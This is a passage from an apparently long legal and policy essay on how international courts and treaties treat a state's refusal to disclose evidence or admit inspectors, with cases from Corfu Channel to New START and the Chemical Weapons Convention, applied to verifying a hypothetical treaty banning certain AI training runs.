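British ministers and lawyers had argued about these papers for three months. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, first wanted to disclose them because a refusal might look "even more sinister" than the contents. He then came to believe disclosure would probably lose Britain its damages, and went along with withholding them under protest. The lord chancellor at first agreed with him, but in January 1949 he argued for handing the orders over. He thought the Court was bound to draw adverse inferences from a refusal, and that honesty required disclosure in any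 case.

At a meeting on 5 January 1949, officials and lawyers considered what the Court was likely to infer if they refused to produce the orders. They decided that it would not suspect a failed punitive raid, because of the ships' speed and formation, or spying, because sending a squadron through in daylight was a very poor way to spy. The solicitor general then advised that the risk of refusing was preferable to "the certain harm of disclosure", and Clement Attlee, the prime minister, agreed to withhold the orders.

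Secrecy was mostly a pretext for withholding the orders. As Carty concludes, the British government was worried about losing the case. Some passages did reveal radio frequencies and intelligence sources, but the Admiralty itself thought Britain could safely show the orders to the Court alone.

It is harder to say whether the judges would have decided differently if they had seen the orders. Shawcross evidently feared they would have. But the Court already knew that the ships were at action stations and that Britain wanted to test Albania's attitude, and it held that this was lawful. It did not know the scale of the planned bombardment.

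The worst inference would also have been false, because the squadron had no orders to attack first. The evidence on spying is mixed. Britain's representative told the Court that nothing in XCU ordered the ships to reconnoitre, but XCU ONE required lookouts to watch every likely gun position constantly and allowed the admiral to call in aircraft to search for guns. A judge who treated the refusal as a sign of something embarrassing would have been right, but could easily have guessed wrong about what it was.

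### Article 49 and the Serbian minutes

The Court had asked for XCU under Article 49 of its Statute, which lets it call on a party to produce documents or give explanations. The article ends with "Formal note shall be taken of any refusal," but does not specify what the Court should do with the note. Highet (1987) points out in *Evidence, the Court, and the Nicaragua Case* that the Court cannot enforce the request either, because a power to issue binding subpoenas could conflict with the sovereignty of the states before it. Drawing an inference is therefore nearly the only way the judges can put pressure on a party, and they have been reluctant to do it.

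This reluctance mattered a great deal in Bosnia v. Serbia, decided in 2007. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995, and the central dispute was how far the government in Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Bosnia wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body in charge of the Yugoslav army. Passages in the available copies were blacked out, and Serbia said they contained military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain the full text and argued that Serbia's refusal to supply it should shift the burden of proof to Serbia.

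The Court declined to do either. It answered that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It added that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the judges could draw their own conclusions, but the judgment never identifies any that they drew. They found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but not that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it.

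Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented. He expected that the full minutes would have helped answer the main questions, including whether Serbia was responsible for what the Bosnian Serb forces did. He thought that if the Court was not going to demand them, it should at least have shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely, as it had in Corfu Channel.

He had the better argument on this point. Thousands of pages on other matters do not make up for missing pages on the issue that decides the case. The Corfu rule exists because one side controls the evidence, and Belgrade controlled the minutes just as Albania controlled the waters off Saranda. The majority's position has some merit, since the hidden passages might have concerned unrelated military matters, but the judges could have found out by asking for them. They never made a request under Article 49, so there was no formal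 refusal to note. An AI treaty that relies on inferences would need to require somebody to request the evidence.

### Myanmar and its investigators

The Gambia v. Myanmar is closer to a case of refusing inspectors. Myanmar refused to admit the UN fact-finding mission set up to investigate the attacks on the Rohingya, so the investigators interviewed refugees abroad. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia also accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing (*Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence*, The Standard, 2026).

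The judges had less to rely on than in the Bosnian case because no international criminal tribunal had already convicted anyone. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had identified this as a serious difficulty before the judgment. Even so, the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). It was somewhat cautious about the fact-finding mission, which had used a lower standard of proof, but considered its methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to a second UN body that had collected evidence to a criminal standard.

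This was the first ruling in which the Court held a state directly responsible for committing genocide, as Becker and Trapp (2026) note in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the judgment and the joint dissent, the Court voted nine to six and accepted the estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. The Gambia had called this figure conservative and pointed to projections of more than double.

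The International Court of Justice deals with Myanmar's non-cooperation in four of its judgment's 646 paragraphs. Its inference of genocidal intent comes much later, under headings such as discrimination, hate speech, the burning of villages, sexual violence and the scale of the attacks, none of which is about non-cooperation. The case against Myanmar seems to have depended mainly on what outside investigators learned without access. Survivors of a massacre can describe it from a refugee camp, but a secret training run might leave nobody outside the building who could describe it, unless an employee came forward.

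The judgment also has a separate chapter on whether Myanmar obeyed the Court's interim orders of January 2020, one of which was to preserve evidence. Destroying evidence after such an order can itself be a violation, whatever the judges infer from it about genocide.

### A treaty that tells the judges to infer

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules leave less to the judges' discretion. Annex V of the WTO's agreement on subsidies applies when one member claims that another's subsidies have seriously harmed its trade. The government that paid the subsidies usually has the best records of them, so the annex requires every member to cooperate in gathering evidence and sets a 60-day timetable.

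If a government does not cooperate, the complaining member presents its case with the evidence it has and describes the non-cooperation. The panel hearing the dispute may fill the gaps with the best information otherwise available. Under paragraph 7, the panel "should draw adverse inferences" from non-cooperation by any party. Before doing so, it has to consider advice from an official who oversaw the evidence-gathering. The advice covers whether the requests were reasonable and whether the parties tried to answer them.

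This instruction is far more definite than Article 49. It also protects a government that faced excessive demands, which the words "formal note" do not. But "should" is weaker than "shall", and the annex does not specify which fact to infer. A panel could decide that missing records would have shown a subsidy and still not know how large it was.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, considered how far this power extends in its 1999 ruling on Canadian aircraft. Brazil had complained that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of how a state lender had financed one sale to an American airline, and Canada refused. Annex V did not apply because it covers subsidies that are unlawful only if they cause harm, and the agreement bans export subsidies outright.

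The Appellate Body held that panels could draw adverse inferences anyway. It saw no sense in letting them do so for the less serious kind of subsidy but not for the banned kind, and it regarded inference as an ordinary part of finding facts. It also held that members have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information, so Canada's refusal was more than a tactical choice about evidence. But it insisted that an adverse inference is a conclusion reasonably drawn from the facts, not a punishment for withholding information.

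None of this helped Brazil with the sale in question. The panel had chosen not to infer that Canada was hiding a subsidy. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn that inference itself, but that the choice belonged to the panel and was not an error of law. The Appellate Body left Brazil free to bring another complaint about the lender's financing, which it did in 2001.

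## Can one refusal be both a breach and evidence?

A tribunal does not have to choose between treating a refusal as a breach and treating it as evidence of one. The European Court of Human Rights can rule against a government for withholding documents and also count the missing documents against it when deciding what happened. The Court decides separately whether the government provided what it asked for and whether the government committed the violation alleged in the complaint.

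### Article 38 and Rule 44C

Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to "furnish all necessary facilities" for the European Court of Human Rights' examination of a case. The Court's *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) describes this as a procedural obligation that applies both when the Court sends its own investigators and when it works from documents, as it ordinarily does. A state breaches Article 38 by withholding what the Court requested, whatever the missing documents would have shown.

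Rule 44C of the Court's rules of procedure deals with evidence. If a party fails to produce what the Court requested, or otherwise doesn't take part effectively, the judges may draw whatever inferences they think appropriate, or none. Under the same rule, a government's refusal to take part is not in itself a reason to drop the case.

The International Court of Justice has no such pair of rules, only the "formal note" in Article 49 of its Statute.

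### The secret Katyn decision

In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot more than 21,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and other places. Russia opened a criminal investigation in 1990 and closed it in 2004. Relatives of the victims complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate. The Court asked Russia for the top-secret decision that had closed the investigation, and Russia refused.

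The European Court of Human Rights' press release *The Court delivers its Grand Chamber judgment in the Janowiec and Others* (2013) reports that the judges unanimously held that Russia's refusal breached Article 38. But by majorities, they held that they lacked competence to examine the right-to-life complaint and that Russia had not treated the relatives inhumanly.

The American Society of International Law's *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights Issues Judgment* (2013) explains that, according to the majority, the Court could not review an investigation into events that predated the Convention. On the relatives' suffering, the majority reasoned that the prisoners' deaths had become established historical fact by the time Russia joined the Convention. Neither reason had much to do with the missing document.

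Even if the judges had inferred the worst from the 2004 decision, such as that the whole investigation was a sham, they would have had no power to rule on the investigation. An adverse inference can fill a gap in the facts, but it can't extend a court's jurisdiction back in time. Similarly, if the company had finished its training run at state A's data centre before the treaty took effect, A could still breach its duty to cooperate by locking the gate, but no inference from that refusal would make the earlier run a breach.

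Russia had argued that its secrecy laws prevented disclosure. The Court answered that a state cannot use domestic law to excuse its failure to comply with a treaty, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *ECHR Judgement on investigation into Katyń massacre*. The Court also saw no real security interest in the secrecy, because Russia's leaders had long acknowledged Soviet responsibility for the killings. It therefore examined whether the secrecy claim was justified, which the judges in the Corfu Channel case had not done.

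### The CIA prison in Poland

Al Nashiri v. Poland is a better example of the two routes together, because the Court treated Poland's refusal to hand over documents as both a breach and evidence. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a terrorist suspect, said the CIA had held and tortured him in a secret prison in Poland with the Polish government's knowledge. A second detainee, known as Abu Zubaydah, brought a parallel case. The Court repeatedly asked Poland for documents, but Poland refused, citing confidentiality and an ongoing criminal investigation.

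The Court had tried to remove the first excuse in advance. The official summary, European Court of Human Rights' *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), recounts that the Court had guaranteed from the start that it would keep sensitive material confidential. It gave the parties' written submissions the same protection, held a closed hearing on the evidence, and was willing to accept some documents redacted. Poland replied that the Court's rules did not offer enough protection and were in any case only an "act of an internal nature". The Court disagreed, since the Convention gives it the power to make those rules. It also said that it did not need a Polish prosecutor's permission to see the file. It unanimously found that Poland had failed to comply with Article 38.

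It then found beyond reasonable doubt that both men had arrived in Poland on a CIA aircraft on 5 December 2002 and that the CIA had held them there until their removal in June and September 2003. It also found that Poland had known what the CIA was doing.

It is less clear how much the refusal contributed to these findings. Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reported that the Court thought it appropriate to draw negative inferences from Poland's failure. The official summary doesn't mention inferences. It attributes the findings to experts, witnesses and international inquiries, and there was plenty of such material. For instance, the applicants relied on a report by the CIA's inspector general and on Red Cross interviews with 14 detainees, including both applicants.

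The refusal probably strengthened a case that was already strong. If it made a difference, it was probably on the question of what Polish officials knew, because the answer was in Polish files. But the Court had other facts on that question too, such as Poland's help in disguising the flights and its special procedure for landing them.

The Court also did not assume the worst because of Poland's secrecy. It thought it unlikely that Polish officials had witnessed the interrogations or knew exactly what happened in them. It held Poland responsible for making the programme possible and doing nothing to stop it, which is less serious than taking part in torture.

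### Russia stops answering

Russia refused far more in the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought over the war in Ukraine and the shooting down of flight MH17. Its last real contributions were a two-page letter on 5 March 2022 and a video file five days later. After that it answered none of the Court's questions, filed no written arguments and stayed away from the hearing in June 2024.

Russia's absence did not lead to a default judgment. The European Court of Human Rights still required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than it had applied when deciding whether to admit the complaints. It relied on a very large body of evidence, including the work of a UN commission of inquiry that had visited Ukraine many times and conducted hundreds of interviews. It gave significant weight to the commission's factual reporting but was more cautious about its legal conclusions. The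 Court also refused Ukraine's request to cover practices that continued after 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention, even though Russia was not there to oppose the request.

Russia's conduct did affect the findings in at least three ways. According to the judgment's headnote, the Court drew inferences from the limited access of independent monitors and outside observers. Russia had kept these people out of the territory, a separate refusal from its silence in court.

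The Court treated Russia's silence as evidence when it considered whether senior officials had tolerated the abuses. The judges noted that Russia had given no details of any investigation into war crimes by its own forces, despite extensive public reports that called for one. They weighed this together with the scale of the abuses and the evidence that Moscow had directed events.

The third effect was closer to a presumption. In an earlier decision in November 2022, after a hearing that Russia attended that January, the Court found that Russia controlled the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine. It said Russia could try to show at the next stage that the separatists did not hold a particular place or commit a particular act, but Russia never tried. Its absence then mattered because it left established facts unanswered, and the Court did not have to treat the absence as a sign of guilt.

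After ruling on the alleged abuses, the Court found a separate breach of Article 38. Russia's departure from the Convention system did not excuse the breach, because its duty to cooperate continued in cases about events before it left. An AI treaty needs a similar rule. Without one, a state asked about last year's training runs could withdraw from the treaty to avoid answering.

In the MH17 part of the case, an international team of investigators had suspended its work because Russia would give it no information and the evidence on further suspects was not conclusive enough. The Court found that Russia's lack of cooperation had materially affected the team's ability to investigate the role of the Russian armed forces and senior politicians. It counted that obstruction as part of a violation of the right to life, which includes a duty to investigate deaths. Russia lost the case, but its refusal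 may still have benefited its leaders by hindering the investigation into their role.

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also ruled on MH17 without Russia. Russia left the proceedings in June 2024, saying that it did not accept the Council's authority. In May 2025 the Council voted that the claims of Australia and the Netherlands were well founded in fact and law. The Council is made up of member states, much like the one imagined for state A, so its vote shows that a body other than a court can decide the merits of a case after the accused state has left.

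### The New START inspections

Governments can also find that a refusal is a breach without inferring anything worse from it. The United States did this with Russia under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States gave notice of an inspection in August 2022, Russia declared all of its facilities temporarily exempt.

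The treaty did allow temporary exemptions, but the State Department argued that the clause was for specific conditions at specific facilities and that Russia had named none (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, 2023). Russia's stated reason was that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. The department replied that they could come on commercial flights or authorised inspection aircraft.

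In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was in noncompliance, in the ordinary sense rather than the IAEA's procedural one, because it had refused inspections and failed to attend a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. The department was much more careful about warheads, saying it was "unable to make a determination that Russia remained in compliance throughout 2022" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the department thought it was probably still under the limit at the end of the year. *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda, 2023) emphasises that the department called the lack of inspections a serious concern but "not a determination of noncompliance".

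The department believed that Russia was mainly reacting to Western measures over the invasion of Ukraine, though a more suspicious reader could have argued that a country one warhead below its limit had just shut out the people who count warheads. A refusal is weaker evidence of a banned activity when the state has an obvious, unrelated motive for refusing. The United States also wanted to keep the treaty, and an official said that both problems were "easily remedied". Russia could have cured the breach by letting inspectors in, whereas an accusation of extra warheads would have been much harder to withdraw.

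The chair of the House Armed Services Committee conflated the two findings, responding that the military needed to assume Russia "has or will be breaching" the limits. That may be reasonable advice for military planners, who prepare for things nobody has proved, but it was a misreading of the report, as Korda says.

The US State Department became more suspicious as its information aged. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the New START treaty. It stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, contains five findings of noncompliance, none of them about the number of warheads. They concern inspections, commission meetings, notifications, the twice-yearly data and discussions about sharing data from missile tests.

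On that question the department again could not determine whether Russia had complied. It was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern.

This uncertainty follows from how the checks worked. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, up to ten times a year across all bases. American satellites alone could not supply this information. The department admitted that even full inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads. Anyone who based a finding on the refusal alone would therefore have claimed to know something that inspectors might not have been able to establish even with full access.

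The American response also matched the breach that the department had found. The United States stopped providing its own data in March 2023 and its notifications in June. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may take to push another back into compliance. They had to be proportionate and reversible. It did not claim that Russia's refusal entitled it to deploy more warheads.

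The countermeasures did not bring the inspectors back. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a record of noncompliance over Russia's refusals, with no large-scale activity above the limits but a possible small excess in 2024.

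The United States, rather than an independent body, made these findings about its rival, and Russia rejected the accusations and made its own. American officials chose to separate the refusal from the warhead question. A different administration could have conflated the two, and no court could have corrected it.

### Does this punish one act twice?

Suppose the council suspends state A's vote for refusing to admit the inspectors. A few months later an engineer provides training logs, and the council imposes economic sanctions for a banned training run, citing the logs, the electricity records and the refusal. A complains that the council has now punished it twice for the same refusal.

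A has mostly not been punished twice for one refusal, because the second sanction is for the training run. The council would have had to acquit A of that charge if the evidence had not persuaded it that a run took place. Domestic law works in a similar way. An accountant who burns the books may go to prison for destroying evidence, and a jury may also treat the fire as a sign that the books were false, but any sentence for fraud punishes the fraud rather than the fire. The WTO's Appellate Body drew the same distinction in the Canadian aircraft case.

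The reverse rule, under which the council could use a refusal only once, would also have an odd result. By accepting the suspended vote, A would in effect gain the right to keep the locked gate out of evidence in the case about training.

But the objection is sound in some cases. Suppose the council has no electricity records and no engineer, and declares a banned run simply because A refused entry. The council may call this an inference, but it is treating refusal as a deemed breach, which the treaty does not provide for. It can check for this mistake by setting the refusal aside and looking at the remaining evidence. If that evidence had to prove the run by itself, there would be no point in inferring anything from the refusal, but it should at least point towards a banned run and not merely towards a busy data centre.

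A could also fairly object if the council penalised the obstruction and then increased the sanction for training because of it, since that would count the same conduct twice. The council could avoid this by ignoring the obstruction when it sets the sanction for training, or by deducting the penalty for obstruction from that sanction.

The two sanctions should also end for different reasons. If A opens the building and the logs contain only customer queries, the council has to lift any sanction for training, because its factual basis is gone. The finding that A refused inspectors for two months remains true. If the council can't say which of its measures would lapse at that point, it has probably confused the two charges.

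The European Court of Human Rights has had an easier time with this problem than an AI council would, because an Article 38 finding carries so little penalty for a state. In *Case of Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), the Court dismissed both of the relatives' damages claims. The two men in the Polish cases received €100,000 each, but there the Court had also found torture and secret detention. A state has little reason to complain of double punishment when the only penalty for the refusal itself is a finding in a judgment. A treaty that attaches real penalties to a refusal would need the safeguards above more than the Court does.

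### If only the refusal is proved

The International Court of Justice faced a related question in its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission first and to notify Argentina, but it had not done so properly. Argentina also accused it of failing to protect the river from pollution.

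The Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but, by eleven votes to three, that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. Argentina had argued that the two sets of duties were so closely connected that breaking the first automatically meant breaking the second. The Court accepted that they were connected, since notification helps to prevent pollution, but held that a state answers for each set separately. The ruling is about as direct a rejection of the deemed breach as an international court has given, although it applies only where the treaty does not provide for one.

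Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the one mill that had begun operating. The Court refused, and held that its declaration of a procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction, the legal term for a remedy that acknowledges a wrong without compensating for a loss. That seems fair on these facts, because dismantling a working mill over a missing notification would have been drastic when nobody had proved that it was polluting the river unlawfully.

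The judgment applies less well to a locked data centre. By 2010 the mill had been running for more than two years and both sides could test the water, so the Court could decide the pollution question on evidence. Uruguay's failure to notify was also in the past. State A's refusal is ongoing, and it prevents anyone from deciding whether a banned run took place. Declaring the refusal a breach would not give the council the missing evidence.

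Under general international law, a state must stop a continuing breach, so a tribunal with jurisdiction over the duty to cooperate could do more than declare a breach and order A to let the inspectors in. In the Ukraine case, the Strasbourg judges went somewhat further and told Russia to help set up an international mechanism to identify the Ukrainian children it had taken and return them safely. But they ordered this as a remedy for the transfers of children, which they had already found proved, not for Russia's silence in court.

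An order to admit inspectors may also come too late, because a tribunal may need months to hear the case and a company can delete its training logs in an afternoon. Drafters who want inspectors to see those logs would have to include in the treaty a deadline for entry and a duty to preserve the logs from the moment inspectors ask for them.

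## How much does a refusal reveal when innocent parties also refuse?

A refusal is evidence of a banned activity only to the extent that violators refuse more often than innocent parties do. If every data centre in the world turned inspectors away, the council would learn nothing from a refusal in state A, whereas if only violators did, the refusal would prove a violation. Real refusals fall somewhere in between. The treaty can make them stronger evidence by protecting companies' secrets during inspections, because innocent companies would then be more likely to let inspectors in.

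### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 data centres look about as suspicious as the one in state A, and 100 of them have carried out a banned training run. Before inspectors ask to enter, each has a 10% chance of being a violator. Suppose also that 90% of the violators and 30% of the innocent operators refuse entry. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often operators would refuse an AI inspection.

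If inspectors tried to visit all 1,000 sites, 360 would refuse, including 90 with a banned run and 270 innocent ones. A refusal therefore raises the council's estimate of the chance that a site has a banned run from 10% to 25%, but three out of four sites that refuse are still innocent.

Now suppose the treaty offers protected access, meaning that inspectors answer the question about training while seeing as little else as possible. If only 3% of innocent operators still refuse, they produce 27 refusals instead of 270, while violators still produce 90. The chance that a refusing operator is in breach is then 77%. Violators refuse as often as before, so refusal is stronger evidence only because fewer innocent operators refuse.

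The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a breach after a refusal = odds before it × (share of violators who refuse ÷ share of innocents who refuse)

A suspicion of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If 90% of violators and 30% of innocent operators refuse, violators refuse 3 times as often, so a refusal raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If violators refuse 30 times as often, the odds rise to 30 to 9, or 77%. To reach 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, they would have to refuse 171 times as often. If 90% of violators refuse, no more than about one innocent operator in 190 could do so. It is hard to imagine an inspection system that could count on so few innocent refusals, so a council that needs near-certainty can't get it from a refusal alone.

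How suspicious the council should be after a refusal depends heavily on the other evidence. If an engineer's testimony had already raised the suspicion to 50%, a refusal would raise it to 75% without protected access and to 97% with it. But the refusal should raise suspicion only if it adds new information. If the council suspected state A partly because its government is secretive, it shouldn't count that secrecy again when state A refuses inspectors.

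Once refusing looked so damning, some violators would also adapt by letting the inspectors in and hoping they missed the breach. If only 45% of violators refused, along with 3% of innocent parties, a refusal would mean a 63% chance of a breach instead of 77%. The council should still welcome that change if its inspectors can recognise a banned run once inside, because they would get into many more of the buildings where banned runs took place.

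### Why innocent parties refuse

A data centre may run models for an army or an intelligence service, and few governments want foreigners near that work. Military secrecy is also a convenient excuse, as happened with Britain's withheld XCU orders.

Companies worry about trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists algorithms, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) among the industry's most sensitive information. Inspectors may also take knowledge with them when they leave. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) estimates that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The paper treats this gap as a problem of recruitment and retention, but a company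 could also reasonably fear that an inspector who reads its code will later work for a competitor.

Some of the secrets belong to customers. Baker and colleagues point out that the data people send to a model can include medical records or classified intelligence. An operator may have promised not to show this data to anyone.

Governments may also fear espionage or attack, and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors while under threat of bombing is an extreme case. Baker and colleagues accept that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns more generally that someone could use verification mechanisms to do harm, and a government with nothing to hide could still worry about that.

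Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is a narrower reason to refuse. In EU competition investigations, it covers a company's outside lawyers but not its in-house ones, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the Akzo Nobel case in 2010. A council should infer nothing from a refusal to hand over privileged letters, because innocent companies have as much reason to protect them as guilty companies do. But privilege would rarely justify withholding a chip's activity logs.

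Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years before the 2003 invasion. But American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, and concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have some.

Guilty parties give the same reasons for refusing as innocent ones. Dorn and Scott (2000) recall in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* that North Korea offered a series of excuses while refusing IAEA inspectors and claimed to be in full compliance. The council can learn more by offering an inspection that would remove the party's stated worry and seeing whether the party accepts.

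### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies this idea. Its members had to open chemical plants with trade secrets, and sometimes military bases, to foreign inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets each member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other state must permit it, so refusing is a breach in itself. The request goes to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the Council's members vote to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Board must first vote for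 an "essential and urgent" demand.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It may propose a different inspection perimeter, but this must contain the whole area the accuser named. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours of talks at the site, the inspected state's perimeter applies. The team must get inside within 108 hours of reaching the country. No national of either state may serve on the team, which should ease the fear of spies a little, although the accuser may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The final report records any refusal to admit the observer.

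Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access. They negotiate with the state over what they may see, and the state may, for example:

- remove sensitive papers from offices and cover sensitive equipment
- log off its computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or the traces these leave behind
- let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
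- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The state may not use these protections to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. It must also try to show that what it covered is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

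This duty to offer alternatives separates innocent refusers from guilty ones better than their excuses do. A state protecting a secret radar can usually find some way to show that the site isn't a nerve-gas plant, which is much harder for a state that is hiding one.

In their final report, the inspectors must assess the degree and nature of the access and cooperation they received, as well as what they found. The report goes to every member of the Convention. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost. The treaty does not specify what the Council should conclude from poor cooperation. But a graded assessment is more useful than the "formal note" that the International Court of Justice takes of a refusal, because it lets the Council distinguish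 a state that covered two control panels from one that kept the team in the car park.

### The inspection that nobody had requested

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW had instead investigated suspected chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere through ad hoc missions. So there is no record of how often innocent states would refuse a challenge inspection, or of how much managed access would reduce those refusals. The Convention's drafters might have hoped for the fall from 30% to 3% used in the calculation, but no experience yet supports it.

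Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection after the 2018 chemical attack on Douma instead of launching air strikes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, as Syria did in Russia. A patron would need three-quarters of the Executive Council on its side to stop an inspection, so the obstacle seems to be that governments don't want to make the accusation. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another.

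Automatic triggers would make refusals more common and less informative. A government that accuses a rival usually has some intelligence, but an alarm triggered by unusual power use will also go off at many innocent sites. If only 1% of the sites that set it off have broken the ban, and 90% of those sites refuse inspection along with 3% of the innocent ones, then a site that refuses has a 23% chance of being in breach. The trigger may still be worth having, because inspectors can clear most of the sites quickly, but the council would need more evidence against those that refuse.

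Disorganisation can also look like obstruction. By the end of May 2025, 51 members of the Convention had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given the OPCW no usable answer about visas. If an inspection team missed its deadline in one of these countries, the cause might be a cover-up or just a badly run ministry.

### When may a party stay silent?

The law sometimes gives people a right to refuse. Courts have decided how far inspectors can override that right and what a judge may conclude when someone relies on it.

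In Orkem v Commission (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the European Commission could demand from companies it suspected of running a plastics cartel. The court held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps to prove the case against it. But the Commission can't force the company to admit the infringement, because proving it is the Commission's job. Under a similar rule, inspectors could require the company in state A to produce its chip logs and say who used the chips on which days, but not to say whether it had broken the training ban.

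Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover or risk punishment for contempt of court. Prosecutors then used his answers against him at his criminal trial. In Saunders v. United Kingdom (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that using the answers this way made the trial unfair, but it didn't object to the questioning itself. It also said the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents obtained under a warrant or blood samples. The right would therefore seem not to cover existing chip logs, though it would cover an engineer's forced explanation of them, at least if prosecutors wanted to use it against the engineer.

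The same court ruled on a defendant's silence in Murray v. United Kingdom, also in 1996. Police had found John Murray in a Belfast house where the IRA had been holding an informer captive. He gave no explanation to the police or at his trial, and the judge counted this against him, as Northern Irish law allowed. The European Court accepted the inference, although it found that the police had wrongly kept him from a lawyer for the first 48 hours. A court may not convict someone solely or mainly because they stayed silent, but it may take the silence into account if the other evidence clearly calls for an explanation. The calculation above supports much the same rule, because a refusal can turn a 50% suspicion into a strong case, but not a 10% suspicion.

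Orkem protects companies, but less fully than the law protects individuals. Saunders and Murray protect people facing criminal charges, and courts have not settled how far a company could rely on them. In the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

None of these rules protects a state. A government in a dispute before an international court isn't a criminal defendant, and the European Court of Human Rights requires governments to hand over documents under Article 38 even if the documents would prove a violation. State A could object on behalf of the company's employees if it feared for their rights in a criminal trial. It would have to rely on the treaty's provisions on national security and managed access to protect its own secrets.

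### What is different about AI

The weights of a leading model may be very expensive to produce, but they fit on a few portable disks, and anyone who copies them has the finished product. An IAEA inspector can't carry off an enrichment plant, so innocent AI developers have a better reason to keep inspectors out than most nuclear operators do, unless the inspection can avoid the weights altogether.

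Digital records are also much easier to destroy than physical traces. Inspectors found uranium particles in Iran and Syria long after the activities that produced them, but they can't recover deleted logs by swabbing a site. The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be far too slow for digital records, since a state can have five days between the 12 hours' notice and the deadline for entry. During that time it must record vehicles leaving the site, which can help show whether drums of chemicals were removed but not whether files were deleted. Managed access also lets the state log off its computers, which are what inspectors would need to examine at a data centre.

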